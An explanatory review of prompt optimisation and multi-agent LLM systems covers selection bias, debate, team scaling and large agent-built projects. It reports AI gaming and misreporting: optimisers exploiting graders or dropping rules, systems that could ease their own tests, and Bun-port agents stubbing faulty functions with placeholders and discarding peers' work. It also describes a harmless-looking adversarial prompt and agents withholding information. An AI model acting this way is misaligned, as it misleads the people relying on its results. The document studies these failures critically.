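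In *HERO* (2026), researchers ran Meta-Harness on database queries and programming tasks, with GPT-5 as the proposer. GPT-5 wrote three harnesses per round for 4 to 11 rounds, and the program kept the original harness if none of the new ones beat it. The researchers also gave the proposer no access to the evaluation examples or their answers. This precaution matters more when the candidate is code, because code can open files.

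*Harness-Aware Self-Evolving* uses a single model that solves tasks and edits its own harness, and it also trains the model's parameters. The paper also covers repairs to the evaluation code. A repaired test gives better feedback, but a system that edits its tests could also make them easier to pass. People therefore need to keep at least one measure that the system can't change.

### How selection misleads

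Suppose thirty prompts are equally good, and each leads to the right answer 70% of the time. A program scores each of them on twenty examples. A given prompt has only a 3.5% chance of getting 18 or more right. But the chance that at least one of the thirty does so is

1 − (1 − 0.035)³⁰ ≈ 66%.

On average, the best of the thirty prompts gets 17.9 out of 20, or 89%. The program reports that it has improved the prompt from 70% to about 90%, but the winning prompt will still get only about 70% on new examples.

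This is the *winner's curse*. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) gives a general formula. On a fresh selection set, the measured gain of the best of K candidates overstates its true gain by an average of

(1 − h²) · σ · κ_K,

where σ is the spread of the measured scores, κ_K is the expected maximum of K draws from a standard normal distribution, and h² is the share of a candidate's measured lead that is real. In the example, h² is zero because the prompts are equally good, σ is 10.2 points and κ₃₀ is about 2.04, which gives 21 points. The exact figure is 19, since no prompt can score above 100%.

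With 200 examples per prompt instead of 20, the best of the 30 prompts would appear to score about 77%. That takes 6,000 runs instead of 600, which helps explain why GEPA spends most of its rollouts on validation. Anthropic's 20 or so test queries could reveal a large improvement, but they would be a poor basis for choosing among 30 similar prompts.

A loop can also accept harmful changes. Suppose a rewrite lowers a prompt's true score by two points, and the measurement has a standard error of two points. The rewrite will look like an improvement about one time in six, and in those cases the apparent gain will average about one point. If most proposals are harmful, a loop that accepts every apparent gain will accept many harmful changes.

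*Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* (2026) measured the effect in real runs. In one, GEPA compared nine candidates on 100 HotpotQA questions. Chance alone would typically make the best of nine look 2.6 points better than the starting prompt. On separate test questions, GEPA's winner scored 0.8 points below the starting prompt, a difference too small to mean much. Two other runs each showed a validation gain of 6 points. In the first, chance alone would typically produce a larger gain, and the test gain was only 0.4 points. In the second, chance alone would produce a smaller gain in 95% of cases, and the test gain was 4.4 points.

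Yang and colleagues found that OPRO's training scores were often 5 to 20 points above its test scores. They argued that this does little harm if all the candidates are inflated to a similar extent, because the best one still scores highest. That is a fair defence of the choice of prompt, but the reported score is still inflated. The usual remedy is to keep some examples out of the search and use them only to score the final prompt. GEPA's published results come from such a test set, so the winner's curse can't explain them.

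### Instructions that nobody wrote

A separate test set doesn't help if the score measures the wrong thing. When APE searched for an instruction that would produce rhymes, four of the five instructions on its shortlist were to repeat the input word. Every word rhymes with itself, so the scores were nearly perfect. When it searched for an instruction that would make answers truthful, some of those it found led the model to reply "No comment".

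These cases of specification gaming are easy to spot. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a subtler one, in which a model graded an agent's explanations of its decisions. The grader gave higher scores to explanations that used certain technical terms, so the optimiser rewrote the agent's prompt to make every explanation begin with boilerplate full of those terms. The scores rose, but the explanations were no better. The grader's developers had adjusted it until it agreed with human labels 80% of the time on a small subset of the material, but it agreed only 51.9% of the time on the full set.

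An optimiser can also drop a rule if the score doesn't measure whether the agent follows it. If the charity in the earlier example optimised its pricing agent's prompt for complete price tables, a version without "don't contact any supplier" would probably score higher, since some suppliers give prices only on request.

Companies often replace their models, and the evidence is mixed on whether an optimised prompt will suit the new one. When Agrawal and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 Mini the prompts that GEPA had written for Qwen3 8B, its average score rose by 9 points, compared with 12 for prompts optimised on GPT-4.1 Mini itself. *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (2026) tried 49 transfers between models on chess puzzles, of which 31 helped and 16 hurt. But when *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) exchanged system prompts among eleven models on a test of logical inference,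 accuracy fell by an average of 1.4%. A prompt that explains the task, like GEPA's page on the second search, probably transfers better than one that compensates for a particular model's mistakes, but either kind needs testing again when the model changes.

The main reply to these worries is that an optimised prompt is still text, so a person can read it, compare it with the previous version, delete a line and run the test again. Nobody can do this with the millions of small changes that reinforcement learning makes to a model's parameters. A reviewer would have caught the rhyming instruction in seconds, and had a good chance of noticing the boilerplate or the missing rule about suppliers.

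Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, points out that people can read a prompt and still find it hard to predict the effect of a small change in wording. In Yang and colleagues' experiments, "Let's think step by step" scored 71.8%, "Let's solve the problem together" scored 60.5%, and "Let's work together to solve this problem step by step" scored 49.4%. Few reviewers would have predicted that combining the first two prompts would do worse than either, or that "SOLUTION" would beat all three.

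Those were models from 2023, but Agrawal and colleagues found a similar weakness in GPT-5 Mini. They reversed GEPA's objective to search for harmless-looking additions that would make the model fail at competition mathematics. The resulting prompt kept the original instructions and added trivia, including that honey never spoils and that dolphins sleep with one eye open. Accuracy fell from 76% to 10%, mostly because the model ended its responses with the placeholder "<final answer>" instead of a number. A careful reviewer might have deleted the trivia as irrelevant, but would have had to run the prompt to discover how much it lowered accuracy.

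## When does a group of agents do better than one?

A group of agents tends to do better than one when the work divides into parts that don't depend on each other, and worse when every step depends on the one before. People build groups because several agents can search in different places at once, each agent starts with a fresh context window, and a second agent may notice a mistake the first one missed. A group also uses more tokens than a single agent, which the comparison behind Anthropic's 90.2% gain didn't control for.

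### Votes and debates

The simplest group answers one question several times and takes the most common answer. Suppose five agents each get 70% of problems right. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that at least three of the five are right is

10 · 0.7³ · 0.3² + 5 · 0.7⁴ · 0.3 + 0.7⁵ ≈ 84%.

If five agents are each right 70% of the time and always make the same mistakes, a majority vote is also right 70% of the time. If they agree completely on half the problems and err independently on the rest, the vote is right about 77% of the time. Voting can also lower accuracy when the agents are weak. If five independent agents are each right 40% of the time, a majority of them is right only 32% of the time.

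If a program can test each answer, as it can with much code, the group needs only one right answer among the five. The chance of that is 1 − 0.3⁵, or 99.8%, if the agents make mistakes independently. If they all fail on the same questions, the group would still be right only 70% of the time, because testing can't help when every answer is wrong.

In *multi-agent debate*, the agents also talk to each other. Du and colleagues introduced the best-known version in 2023, in *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate*. Several copies of a model answer a question separately. Each then reads the others' answers and revises its own, and this repeats for a few rounds. An agent can correct a mistake when it sees a better argument, which voting doesn't allow. Du and colleagues reported gains in both reasoning and factual accuracy.

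Debate takes many model calls, though. Three agents that each answer once and revise twice make nine calls, so a fair comparison is with one model that answers nine times and takes a vote, a method called *self-consistency*. Smit and colleagues compared debate with methods of this kind later in 2023. According to *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025), they found that debate did not reliably beat self-consistency and that its benefits depended heavily on the task and the settings.

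One likely reason is that agents become less independent when they read each other's answers. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a forecasting case in which a correct minority view disappeared after the agents criticised each other's work. A plain vote would also have given the wrong answer, but a person reading the separate answers could still have seen the minority view.

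Some evidence favours debate. *Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency* compared the accuracy of debate, self-consistency and two other methods on two sets of reasoning problems, given the same amount of computing. The gains were modest. At the highest budget, the best improvement over a single chain of reasoning was 7.1 percentage points.

### One agent with the same budget

*Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (Tran and Kiela, 2026) compares one agent with five kinds of team on questions that require several linked facts. Every system had the same limit on *thinking tokens*, the tokens a model uses to reason before it answers. None of the systems used tools.

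The sequential team split the question into steps and passed messages from one worker to the next. Another team worked on separate subtasks in parallel. A team with roles had two solvers, a fact extractor and a sceptic. The debaters answered and then criticised each other. In the ensemble, a judge picked one of several independent answers. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, averaged over four models and two sets of questions.

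| System | 100 thinking tokens | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One agent | 29.0 | 41.8 | 42.6 |
| Sequential team | 36.4 | 37.9 | 38.7 |
| Parallel subtasks | 32.2 | 36.9 | 39.9 |
| Roles | 36.3 | 38.1 | 42.3 |
| Debate | 37.0 | 38.8 | 42.0 |
| Ensemble | 28.0 | 33.3 | 42.0 |

With 100 tokens, the models had too little room to reason usefully, whether alone or in teams. With 1,000, the single agent led. With 10,000, three of the teams had nearly caught up, so using a team at that budget mostly wasted effort and lowered scores only slightly. The single agent also used much less of its token allowance. Debate was the most consistent team method, and with the strongest model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, it scored above the standard single agent at every budget on the harder set of questions.

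Tran and Kiela also offer a theoretical argument for the single agent. Let Y be the correct answer, C everything in the single agent's context window, and M the messages that a team produces from C. Since M comes from C, a standard theorem called the data processing inequality gives

I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M),

where I measures how much one quantity reveals about another. A summary can't contain more information about the answer than the text it summarises. So an ideal reader of C would do at least as well as an ideal reader of M.

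Real models overlook things in long or messy contexts, and a good summary may help them more than the full text would. Tran and Kiela tested this by replacing words in the context with random ones. The single agent was ahead when they replaced 30% of the words, but the sequential team was clearly better at 70%. When they instead added irrelevant sentences on a similar topic, the single agent stayed ahead. This gives some support to the argument from fresh context windows, though the team did better only when the context was severely corrupted.

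The inequality also assumes that all the team's information comes from C. Subagents that each search different websites bring back facts that were never in the lead agent's context window, so the theorem doesn't apply to a research team like Anthropic's.

The individual answers show how passing messages between agents affected the results. With one of the Gemini models and 1,000 tokens, only the single agent was right on 124 questions, and only the sequential team was right on 72. The team considered about twice as many people, places and things per question, which sometimes helped it find the right answer but also led it away from the question. In 23 of the 124 cases, the team wrote the right answer in its reasoning but left it out of its reply.

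### Six kinds of work

Kim and colleagues, at Google and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, compared groups on tasks that require an agent to act, unlike the questions above. Their study covers 260 configurations, each a combination of a task, a model and an arrangement of agents. The nine models ranged from small ones such as GPT-5 nano to GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which were among the strongest of 2025. Kim and Liu (2026) summarised an earlier version of the study, with 180 configurations, for Google in *Towards a science of scaling agent systems*.

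The researchers kept the prompts, tools and total token budget the same and changed only the arrangement:

- one agent worked alone;
- independent agents worked in parallel, and the program joined their outputs without comparing them;
- a lead agent divided the task among subagents and combined their results;
- peers debated until they reached a consensus;
- a hybrid had a lead agent but also let the subagents message each other.

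The table shows the average percentage of tasks that three of these arrangements completed, rounded to whole numbers.

| Task | One agent | Independent agents | Lead and subagents |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Financial analysis (Finance-Agent) | 35 | 55 | 63 |
| Office tasks (Workbench) | 63 | 56 | 62 |
| Web research (BrowseComp-Plus) | 32 | 21 | 32 |
| Planning in Minecraft (PlanCraft) | 57 | 17 | 28 |
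| Fixing software bugs (SWE-bench Verified) | 52 | 44 | 51 |
| Command-line tasks (Terminal-Bench) | 34 | 35 | 28 |

On financial analysis, the lead agent's team did 80.8% better than the single agent in relative terms. The lead could have separate subagents research regulatory news, the company's filings and its operations in parallel. The single agent searched one source after another and didn't get far enough with any of them.

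On PlanCraft, by contrast, every kind of group did worse than one agent, by 39% to 70%. To make a diorite wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the diorite to the crafting grid and crafted the wall. In a team, a lead agent split the same job among three subagents. One researched the recipe, another checked the inventory, which all of them could already see, and the third did the crafting. The team used up its budget on messages about a task that needed three actions.

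Groups of peers did best on office tasks and web research, scoring 66% and 35%, but the gains were small. Across all tasks and groups, the average effect of using a group was −0.3%, with a standard deviation of 37.5%, so the average is no guide to how a group will do on a particular task.

Kim and colleagues used only 20 problems for each of the last two tasks in the table, so a single configuration's score could be off by about 20 points, and small differences between scores on those tasks mean little. The independent agents were also at a disadvantage because the program pasted their outputs together without a vote or a test. A group that votes might do considerably better.

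Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* (2026) reports that two models working together on programming performed worse than one alone, which is consistent with the bug-fixing result.

### How errors grow

Long tasks are hard even for a reliable agent. An agent that gets each step right 98% of the time completes a twenty-step job with a probability of 0.98²⁰, or about 67%. If each step depends on the one before, a group can't shorten the job by working in parallel. If four agents take five steps each, and each of the three hand-overs has a 3% chance of losing something essential, the probability falls to about 61%. If a single agent does the job, but a test after each step catches half the mistakes and the agent corrects them, the probability rises to 0.99²⁰, or about 82%.

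Kim and colleagues measured how much work each arrangement needed and how errors grew in it:

| Arrangement | Turns per task | Error amplification | Coordination failures (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One agent | 7.2 | 1.0 | none possible |
| Independent agents | 11.4 | 17.2 | 0 |
| Peers | 26.1 | 7.8 | 3.2 |
| Lead and subagents | 27.7 | 4.4 | 1.8 |
| Hybrid | 44.3 | 5.1 | 12.4 |

The 17.2 is an estimate, based on the tokens in the agents' transcripts, of how much extra work independent agents' errors caused. It can't mean that they gave 17 times as many wrong answers, because single agents already failed about half their tasks. Groups failed about 1.1 to 1.3 times as many tasks as single agents. Once the statistical model accounted for other measures of coordination, the amplification factor had no significant effect on success.

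Groups with a lead agent made fewer errors of two types. Single agents forgot something they had already established in 16% to 25% of cases, compared with 8.3% for groups with a lead and 24.1% for independent agents. The rate of contradictions was 12% to 19% for single agents, 9.1% with a lead and 16.8% for independent agents. Kim and colleagues attribute the improvement to the lead, which compares the subagents' results before combining them. So another model can be a useful check when it has several accounts to compare. The hybrid's extra messages mostly added misunderstandings, and it was also worse at keeping numbers accurate than groups with a lead or groups of peers.

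Having one agent check another helps only if the checker examines the evidence. In another case from *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, a chain of agents produced a confident forecast even though the later agents never verified that the earlier ones had found anything substantial.

### What predicted the outcome

The best predictor of whether a group would help was how well one agent did alone. Kim and colleagues fitted a statistical model in which the effect of adding agents is proportional to

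0.040 − 0.236 · z,

where z is the single agent's success rate, measured in standard deviations from the average. The effect reaches zero at z ≈ 0.17, which corresponds to a success rate of about 45%. Below that, extra agents tend to help, and above it they tend to hurt, because there is less left to gain and the cost of coordination stays.

The evidence for this exact threshold is fairly weak. The 0.040 is statistically indistinguishable from zero, so the crossing point could be some way from 45%. The study also has only six tasks, and when the researchers allowed for that, they could no longer treat the −0.236 as a confirmed effect. The coefficient for the single agent's success rate held up best after their corrections. It is positive, mostly because tasks that are easy for one agent are also easy for groups.

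However, the rule correctly predicted the result for 94% of the 16 pairs of model and task in bug fixing and command-line work. The journal version, *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration* (2026), calls the threshold "a practical selection rule rather than a universal scaling principle". That seems about right, because one agent completed 63% of the office tasks, well above the threshold, and peers still did slightly better. Whether the work divides into independent parts is a more convincing explanation for the results on PlanCraft and financial analysis.

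Kim and colleagues' full predictive model picked the best arrangement for 87% of the configurations they had held back, compared with 54% for a model based only on the language model's capability. The full model was much worse at predicting actual scores, explaining about 37% of their variance. A simpler model using only capability, the number of tools and the number of agents already explained 36%.

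Groups also seemed to lose more efficiency on tasks with many tools, perhaps because each agent had only a share of the budget for using them. This effect also became uncertain after the correction for having only six tasks.

If the rule holds, a better model makes groups less useful on any given task, because one agent's success rate rises past the threshold. But people give better models harder tasks, so groups may not become less useful overall. It makes sense to measure one agent's success rate before trying a group, and to measure it again when the model changes.

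Combining different models, whose mistakes are less alike, improves some groups but not others. In peer debates on web research, a mixture of strong and weak Anthropic models scored 47%, compared with 37% for strong models only, but for Google's models the mixture scored 42% and the strong models 43%. In a further trial of 13 mixed groups, those with a lead agent did 12.6 points worse on average than groups made up only of the stronger model. Mixed peers gained two points, which the researchers attributed largely to the stronger member. The original groups with a lead did better when the strong model was used for the subagents rather than the lead.

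### How many agents

Kim and colleagues also varied the size of the groups from one to nine agents on two Google models. The older, Gemini 2.0 Flash, did best with seven. Gemini 2.5 Pro gained less and less beyond five when it had a lead agent. The number of turns grew faster than the number of agents, roughly as

T = 2.72 · (n + 0.5)^1.724.

For ten agents, this predicts about 157 turns, although that is an extrapolation. With a fixed budget, each turn then gets very few tokens.

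Fred Brooks's *The Mythical Man-Month* argued that adding people to a software project can slow it down. A group of n members has n(n − 1)/2 pairs who might need to talk, so eight agents make 28 pairs and 32 agents make 496.

In *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems*, Wu, Liang and Hu (2026) tested groups of 1 to 32 agents on eight web applications, including an online shop and a library system. All the agents ran on a Kimi model and had roles such as product manager, architect and engineer. The number of tokens used per agent fell as groups grew to around eight agents, then rose.

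This doesn't make eight the best size for a team, because the total number of tokens rose with every increase in size. If one agent used 10,000 tokens and eight used 40,000 in total, the figure per agent would have halved but the total would have quadrupled. A low figure per agent would still be good news if the larger groups had built better applications, but Wu and colleagues did not report quality for the different sizes.

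They did measure quality when they tested their own team design, in which a coordinator assigns work to specialists and limits the messages between them. On five applications, the team completed 84% of the required functions, compared with 51% for MetaGPT, an older system of agents with company roles. But the team used four times as many tokens, so the comparison has the same weakness as Anthropic's. When they compared the team with Claude Code, the single-agent baseline, the budgets were almost equal. The team completed 85.7% and Claude Code 82.0%, and the team took about a third longer. A difference of under four points on five applications is too small to establish that the team is better.

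### How teams fail

In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) examined 1,642 transcripts from seven multi-agent systems doing programming, mathematics and general tasks. Between 41% and 86.7% of attempts failed, depending on the system. Most of the agents ran on models from 2024 and early 2025, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

Six experts, starting without a list of expected failures, read about 150 transcripts averaging over 15,000 lines each and noted every kind of failure they saw. Three annotators then labelled small batches separately and revised the definitions until their agreement reached 0.88, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. The result was a list of 14 kinds of failure in three categories: poor system design, misalignment between agents and inadequate verification. OpenAI's o1 model labelled the full collection. Its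 agreement with the experts was 0.77, and in a test it missed about a quarter of the failures they had marked.

Design problems made up 44.2% of the failures. Agents repeated steps they had already completed (15.7%), didn't notice that the task was finished (12.4%), ignored the task's requirements (11.8%), lost earlier context (2.8%) or stepped out of their roles (1.5%).

*Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) attributes 32.3% of failures to misalignment between agents, which leaves 23.5% for verification. It presents the figures as results from its own transcripts, but those for ignored requirements and roles match Cemri and colleagues' exactly, so the others are probably theirs too. The misalignment failures include agents drifting off the task (7.4%) and guessing when they should have asked for clarification (6.8%). In 9.1% of the failures, an agent checked the work and reached the wrong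 verdict. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) quotes an earlier count from just over 200 transcripts, which had similar proportions of about 42%, 37% and 21%.

In one transcript, an agent in charge of a phone app knew what format a username had to have but didn't tell the supervising agent. The supervisor didn't ask and kept trying to log in with the wrong format. The task failed even though both agents had a working tool and a clear goal.

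Some failures have simple remedies. In ChatDev, a simulated software company, the agent playing the chief product officer sometimes ended a conversation before the chief executive had agreed. Giving the chief executive the final say raised the success rate by 9.4%. Cemri and colleagues conclude that many failures come from the system's design, not only the model's limits, but they don't claim that such fixes are enough to make a system reliable.

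The study has no single agents for comparison, so it can't show how many of the failures came from teamwork. A single agent can also repeat a step or ignore an instruction. But failures such as the missing username format could not have happened if one agent had held all the information.

### Lying scouts and scattered facts

Agents that rely on each other's reports need to know when to believe them. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) tested this with an agent that had to make ten to fifteen decisions, such as which of two routes to take, about a world it couldn't see. Four scripted scouts sent it partly overlapping reports, and one scout told lies that mattered to the decisions. Nobody warned the agent that a scout might be unreliable, but because the reports overlapped, a lie would eventually contradict an honest report.

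Claude Mythos 5 kept choosing the right route about 85% of the time even as the dishonest scout lied more often, while Anthropic's Sonnet models fell to 62%. The Sonnet models would have done better by ignoring a scout as soon as two others contradicted it, a simple rule that Anthropic used as a benchmark. A program can apply this rule without judging a scout's character, at least when the reports are as easy to compare as they were here.

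In another of Anthropic's experiments, agents had to trust facts that only one of them knew. Four agents had to choose between two options, such as two candidates for a job. The facts that all four knew favoured the wrong option, but each agent also had facts of its own, and all the facts together favoured the right one. The agents discussed the choice and then voted.

In 400 trials per model, groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85% of the time. Groups of the other models chose correctly 17% to 36% of the time, which is worse than the 50% expected from random guessing. A single agent that had all the facts was right in nearly every case. Voting didn't correct the mistakes of the lower-scoring groups because all four members had started from the same misleading evidence, so their mistakes weren't independent.

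Discussion fails in this way if agents don't mention what only they know, or if they mention it and the others stick with the apparent consensus. Psychologists have found the same pattern in groups of people. Some models also withhold information even when they gain nothing by it. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, eight models had instructions to maximise their group's revenue, and they lost nothing by sharing. OpenAI's o3 reached 17% of the best possible result, while the weaker o3-mini reached 50%. Small rewards for sharing helped the models that had withheld information, and explicit communication rules roughly doubled the results of models that were willing but disorganised.

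Making agents more sceptical in general wouldn't solve both of the problems Anthropic describes. Anthropic points out that an agent that doubts its peers more will resist the lying scout but will also be slower to accept the one fact that should change the group's mind.

Unlike a human committee, a group of agents can pool scattered facts by copying them all into one agent's context window. This works as long as the facts fit and their owners are willing to share them. Agents that represent different people or companies may have to keep some facts private, which rules this out. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) lists failures that are missing from Cemri and colleagues' taxonomy because the systems Cemri and colleagues studied shared a workspace. In one such failure, an agent never discovers that another agent has the capability it needs.

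## What have large teams of agents built?

Large teams of agents have written a C compiler, a rough web browser and a new version of a program with 22 million downloads a month, each in about two weeks or less. Other teams have produced bad games, and research papers that experts rejected. The software was best when people already had thorough tests for it. Most of the accounts come from companies that sell the models or tools they describe, although outsiders have examined some of the code.

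### A C compiler from 16 agents

A compiler translates programmers' code into instructions for a processor. In February 2026, Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, had 16 agents write a compiler for the language C from scratch, as he describes in *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*. The goal was for it to compile Linux. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.6 and had no internet access.

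The team had no lead agent, and its members sent each other no messages. A program ran each agent in an endless loop, and every session started with an empty context window and a copy of the shared code repository. To claim a task, an agent added a small text file with a name such as "parse_if_statement.txt" to the repository. If two agents claimed the same task, the version-control software forced the second to pick another. When an agent finished, it merged its changes with the other agents' and removed the file. Carlini gave a few agents permanent jobs, such as removing duplicate code or criticising the design.

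Carlini spent most of his effort on the tests and the rest of the agents' environment. He collected existing compiler test suites and wrote scripts that tried to build well-known open-source programs. He kept the tests' printed output short so it wouldn't fill the agents' context windows. He also added an option to run only 1% or 10% of the tests, because agents would otherwise spend hours running them.

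This worked well while there were hundreds of separate failing tests, because each agent could work on a different one. It stopped working when the agents reached the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, which was effectively one huge test. All 16 agents hit the same bug, fixed it, and overwrote each other's fixes.

Carlini used GCC, an established C compiler, to help the agents make progress again. A new test compiled most of the kernel's files with GCC and a random selection with the agents' compiler. If the resulting kernel worked, the fault wasn't in that selection. If it failed, the test recompiled some of the selected files with GCC and tried again, which narrowed the search. Each agent could now look for a different bug in different files. Besides supplying correct results, GCC made it possible to divide the job into independent parts, the kind of work on which Kim and colleagues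 found groups most useful.

The project took nearly 2,000 sessions over two weeks and cost just under $20,000, for 2 billion input tokens and 140 million output tokens. It produced a 100,000-line compiler that can build a working Linux 6.9 for three processor families and passes 99% of the tests in most compiler test suites.

The compiler isn't a replacement for GCC. Even with all its optimisations turned on, it produces less efficient code than GCC does with none. It also relies on GCC for one early stage of starting Linux on x86 processors, because its own code for that stage exceeded 60 kilobytes and Linux allows 32. Its assembler and linker, which turn compiled code into a finished program, were still buggy, so Carlini used GCC's for the demonstration. He tried hard to fix several of these problems, but new features and bug fixes kept breaking features that had worked.

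### Cursor's browser

Cursor, which makes AI programming tools, used a much larger team to build a web browser in January 2026. In *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, Wilson Lin, the engineer behind the project, explains that the company first tried agents of equal rank. The agents claimed tasks in a shared file, which they had to lock before editing. They held the lock too long or failed to release it, and twenty agents did about as much work as two or three.

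Cursor then dropped the locks and rejected an edit only if the file had changed since the agent last read it. This was more reliable, but the agents now avoided difficult tasks and made small, safe changes. None took responsibility for a whole feature.

Carlini's agents were also equals that claimed their own tasks, but they made steady progress. One likely reason is that failing tests gave them a list of tasks, while Cursor's agents had to work out what the project needed next.

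Cursor solved this by having other agents create that list. *Planners* studied the code and wrote tasks, and they could start more planners for particular areas. *Workers* each completed one task without considering the rest of the project. At the end of each cycle, a judge agent decided whether to continue. Cursor also tried an "integrator" agent for quality control, but removed it because it held up the workers.

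The agents ran for nearly a week on OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and wrote over a million lines of code. Lin says they used trillions of tokens but doesn't give a price. His first account mentions hundreds of agents at a time, and his follow-up, *Towards self-driving codebases*, mentions thousands. People designed the system and experimented extensively with its prompts, but the agents made the vast majority of the changes to the browser's code.

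Lin's first account describes the judge, but no test that a worker's code had to pass before it was added to the project. Willison (2026), in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, noted that when Cursor announced the browser, the project's automatic checks were failing and it had no instructions for building the program. Cursor soon added instructions, and Willison got the browser running and was impressed. Google's home page looked mostly right, apart from a huge plus sign near the search button. His own site was legible, though a closing quotation mark appeared several times.

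Reviewers criticized the code. Software Improvement Group's *We analyzed the code of Cursor’s AI-built browser FastRender* (2026) rated it 1.3 out of 5 for maintainability, in the bottom 5% of the systems the company sees. The company counted over three million lines, which may differ from other counts because it examined a later version or counted different files. In The Register's *Cursor shows AI agents capable of shoddy code at scale*, former Mozilla engineer Oliver Medhurst called the browser engine "incredibly bloated". He pointed out that Ladybird and Servo, two other browser projects, do much more with about a million lines each.

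Cursor had presented the browser as an experiment. Jonas Nelle, a Cursor engineer, said he "wouldn't download it and delete Chrome today", Goldman reported in *Cursor used a swarm of AI agents powered by OpenAI* (2026).

Later that month, an engineer working with one agent built a basic browser engine of 20,000 lines in three days. Willison called it "very solid". This shows that a simple browser doesn't require a large team of agents. It isn't a fair test of one agent against thousands, because the engineer guided the agent and the two programs may differ a lot in what they can do.

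### Moving Bun to another language

In May 2026, Jarred Sumner used agents to translate all 535,000 lines of Bun, his program for running JavaScript outside a browser, from the programming language Zig into Rust. Zig programmers manage much of the computer's memory by hand, and memory mistakes had caused many of Bun's crashes. Sumner chose Rust because its compiler rejects many such mistakes.

In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) discloses that Anthropic had bought Bun five months earlier and that he used a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 model. He first spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to express Zig's patterns in Rust, and this discussion became a written guide for the agents. He tried the process on three files before starting on all 1,448.

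At the peak, about 64 agents worked at once, in four copies of the repository. One agent wrote or repaired a piece of code, two others reviewed it for faults, and another applied their corrections. The reviewers saw only the change, not the writer's reasoning, and were told to assume the change was wrong. One reviewer noticed that the new code would release the same memory twice, an error the compiler had not caught.

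The process went wrong several times. Two minutes into the full run, agents began using commands that set aside or discarded each other's work, and Sumner had Claude ban those commands. Later, the compiler reported about 16,000 errors, which the program divided among the agents. Some agents removed errors by replacing the faulty functions with placeholders that did nothing, which was specification gaming, since the goal was for the code to compile. Agents also wrote long comments to justify workarounds. Sumner told the reviewers to reject any code that needed a paragraph of justification, and both problems stopped within a few hours.

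The most important check was Bun's existing test suite, which is written in TypeScript and so could test the Rust version without being translated. On one version of Linux, it has over 60,000 tests, which make nearly 1.4 million individual checks. The number of failing test files fell from 972 to 23 in two days. After 11 days, every test passed on every platform. Sumner confirmed that the tests were running and none had been skipped, then merged the code.

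Bun puts the cost at around $165,000. Sumner thinks the same job would have taken three engineers about a year. He spent most of the 11 days monitoring the agents' output, and when he found a problem he usually changed the instructions that had caused it instead of fixing the code by hand.

The port introduced 19 known regressions, things that had worked before and no longer did. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. For example, Zig's "assert" always runs the code inside it, while Rust's "debug_assert!" skips that code in the version that users receive. As a result, a step needed to refresh web pages during development worked in the debug version but was missing from the released one, and neither the tests nor the reviewers caught it.

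Sumner's team has fixed all 19 and says the new version also fixes 128 older bugs. Claude Code has used the Rust port since June. Willison confirmed this by finding the names of 563 Rust source files in his copy of Claude Code.

### Security flaws and fantasy games

In August 2026, Anthropic reported on 45 agents that searched 15 open-source projects for security flaws. Every agent had the same prompt and its own virtual machine. They shared a forum, reviewed each other's findings, built their own tools and came to specialise in particular types of flaw. A separate arbiter agent decided whether each reported flaw was real and new.

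This swarm, running on Claude Mythos Preview, found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens. Agents that worked independently on assigned parts of the code found 21 using 6.5 million. The swarm used about 100,000 tokens per flaw and the independent agents used about 310,000, so the swarm looks three times as efficient.

But the swarm was also free to search more of the code. Anthropic had limited the independent agents to each project's core directories, and roughly half of the flaws the swarm found were elsewhere. Within the core directories, Anthropic considers the number of tokens used per flaw comparable. By its rounded figures, the swarm used about 200,000 tokens for each flaw there. That would still be fewer than the independent agents used, but they found only 21 flaws, so the difference could be due to chance.

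Anthropic calls the two methods largely complementary because they found only 12 of the same flaws. But those 12 are more than half of what the independent agents found, so running those agents in addition to the swarm added only nine flaws to the swarm's 266. The swarm's total also depends on the judgment of the arbiter, which is another model.

Anthropic also asked swarms of 10 to 80 agents to build a text-based fantasy game in 12 hours, and tried three ways of organising them. In the first, agents formed their own teams. In the second, the prompt prescribed teams, such as programmers, artistic directors and play testers. In the third, one agent acted as chief executive and assigned the work. All three produced bad games that ran at the wrong speed for people, had baffling interfaces and were very hard to learn.

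When swarms of 80 agents on Claude Opus 4.6 wrote games, they proposed 980 changes to the code and merged few of them, often because the changes conflicted. Swarms on newer models merged most of theirs. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview did so mainly by having each agent keep to its own files, while Sonnet 5 did so even though its agents shared files. The games were poor in every case, despite the better teamwork. A program could have tested whether the game ran at a reasonable speed, but it's much harder to write a test for whether people will enjoy it. The play testers were agents too, with no more experience of being a human player than the agents that wrote the game.

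### Mathematics and AI research

*AI co-mathematician* (Zheng, von Glehn and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind workspace in which agents based on Gemini models write ordinary, informal proofs and other agents review them. The system doesn't have a proof checker, which is a program that verifies every step of a proof written in a formal language.

A mathematician and a lead agent first agree on a question and a set of goals. Each goal then gets its own coordinator, which can create subagents to search the literature, run calculations or attempt a proof. The agents share a file system and message each other. Code has to pass its tests and satisfy a reviewer agent, and a report is complete only when all its reviewers approve it. Otherwise, the system tells the mathematician that the report has unresolved problems.

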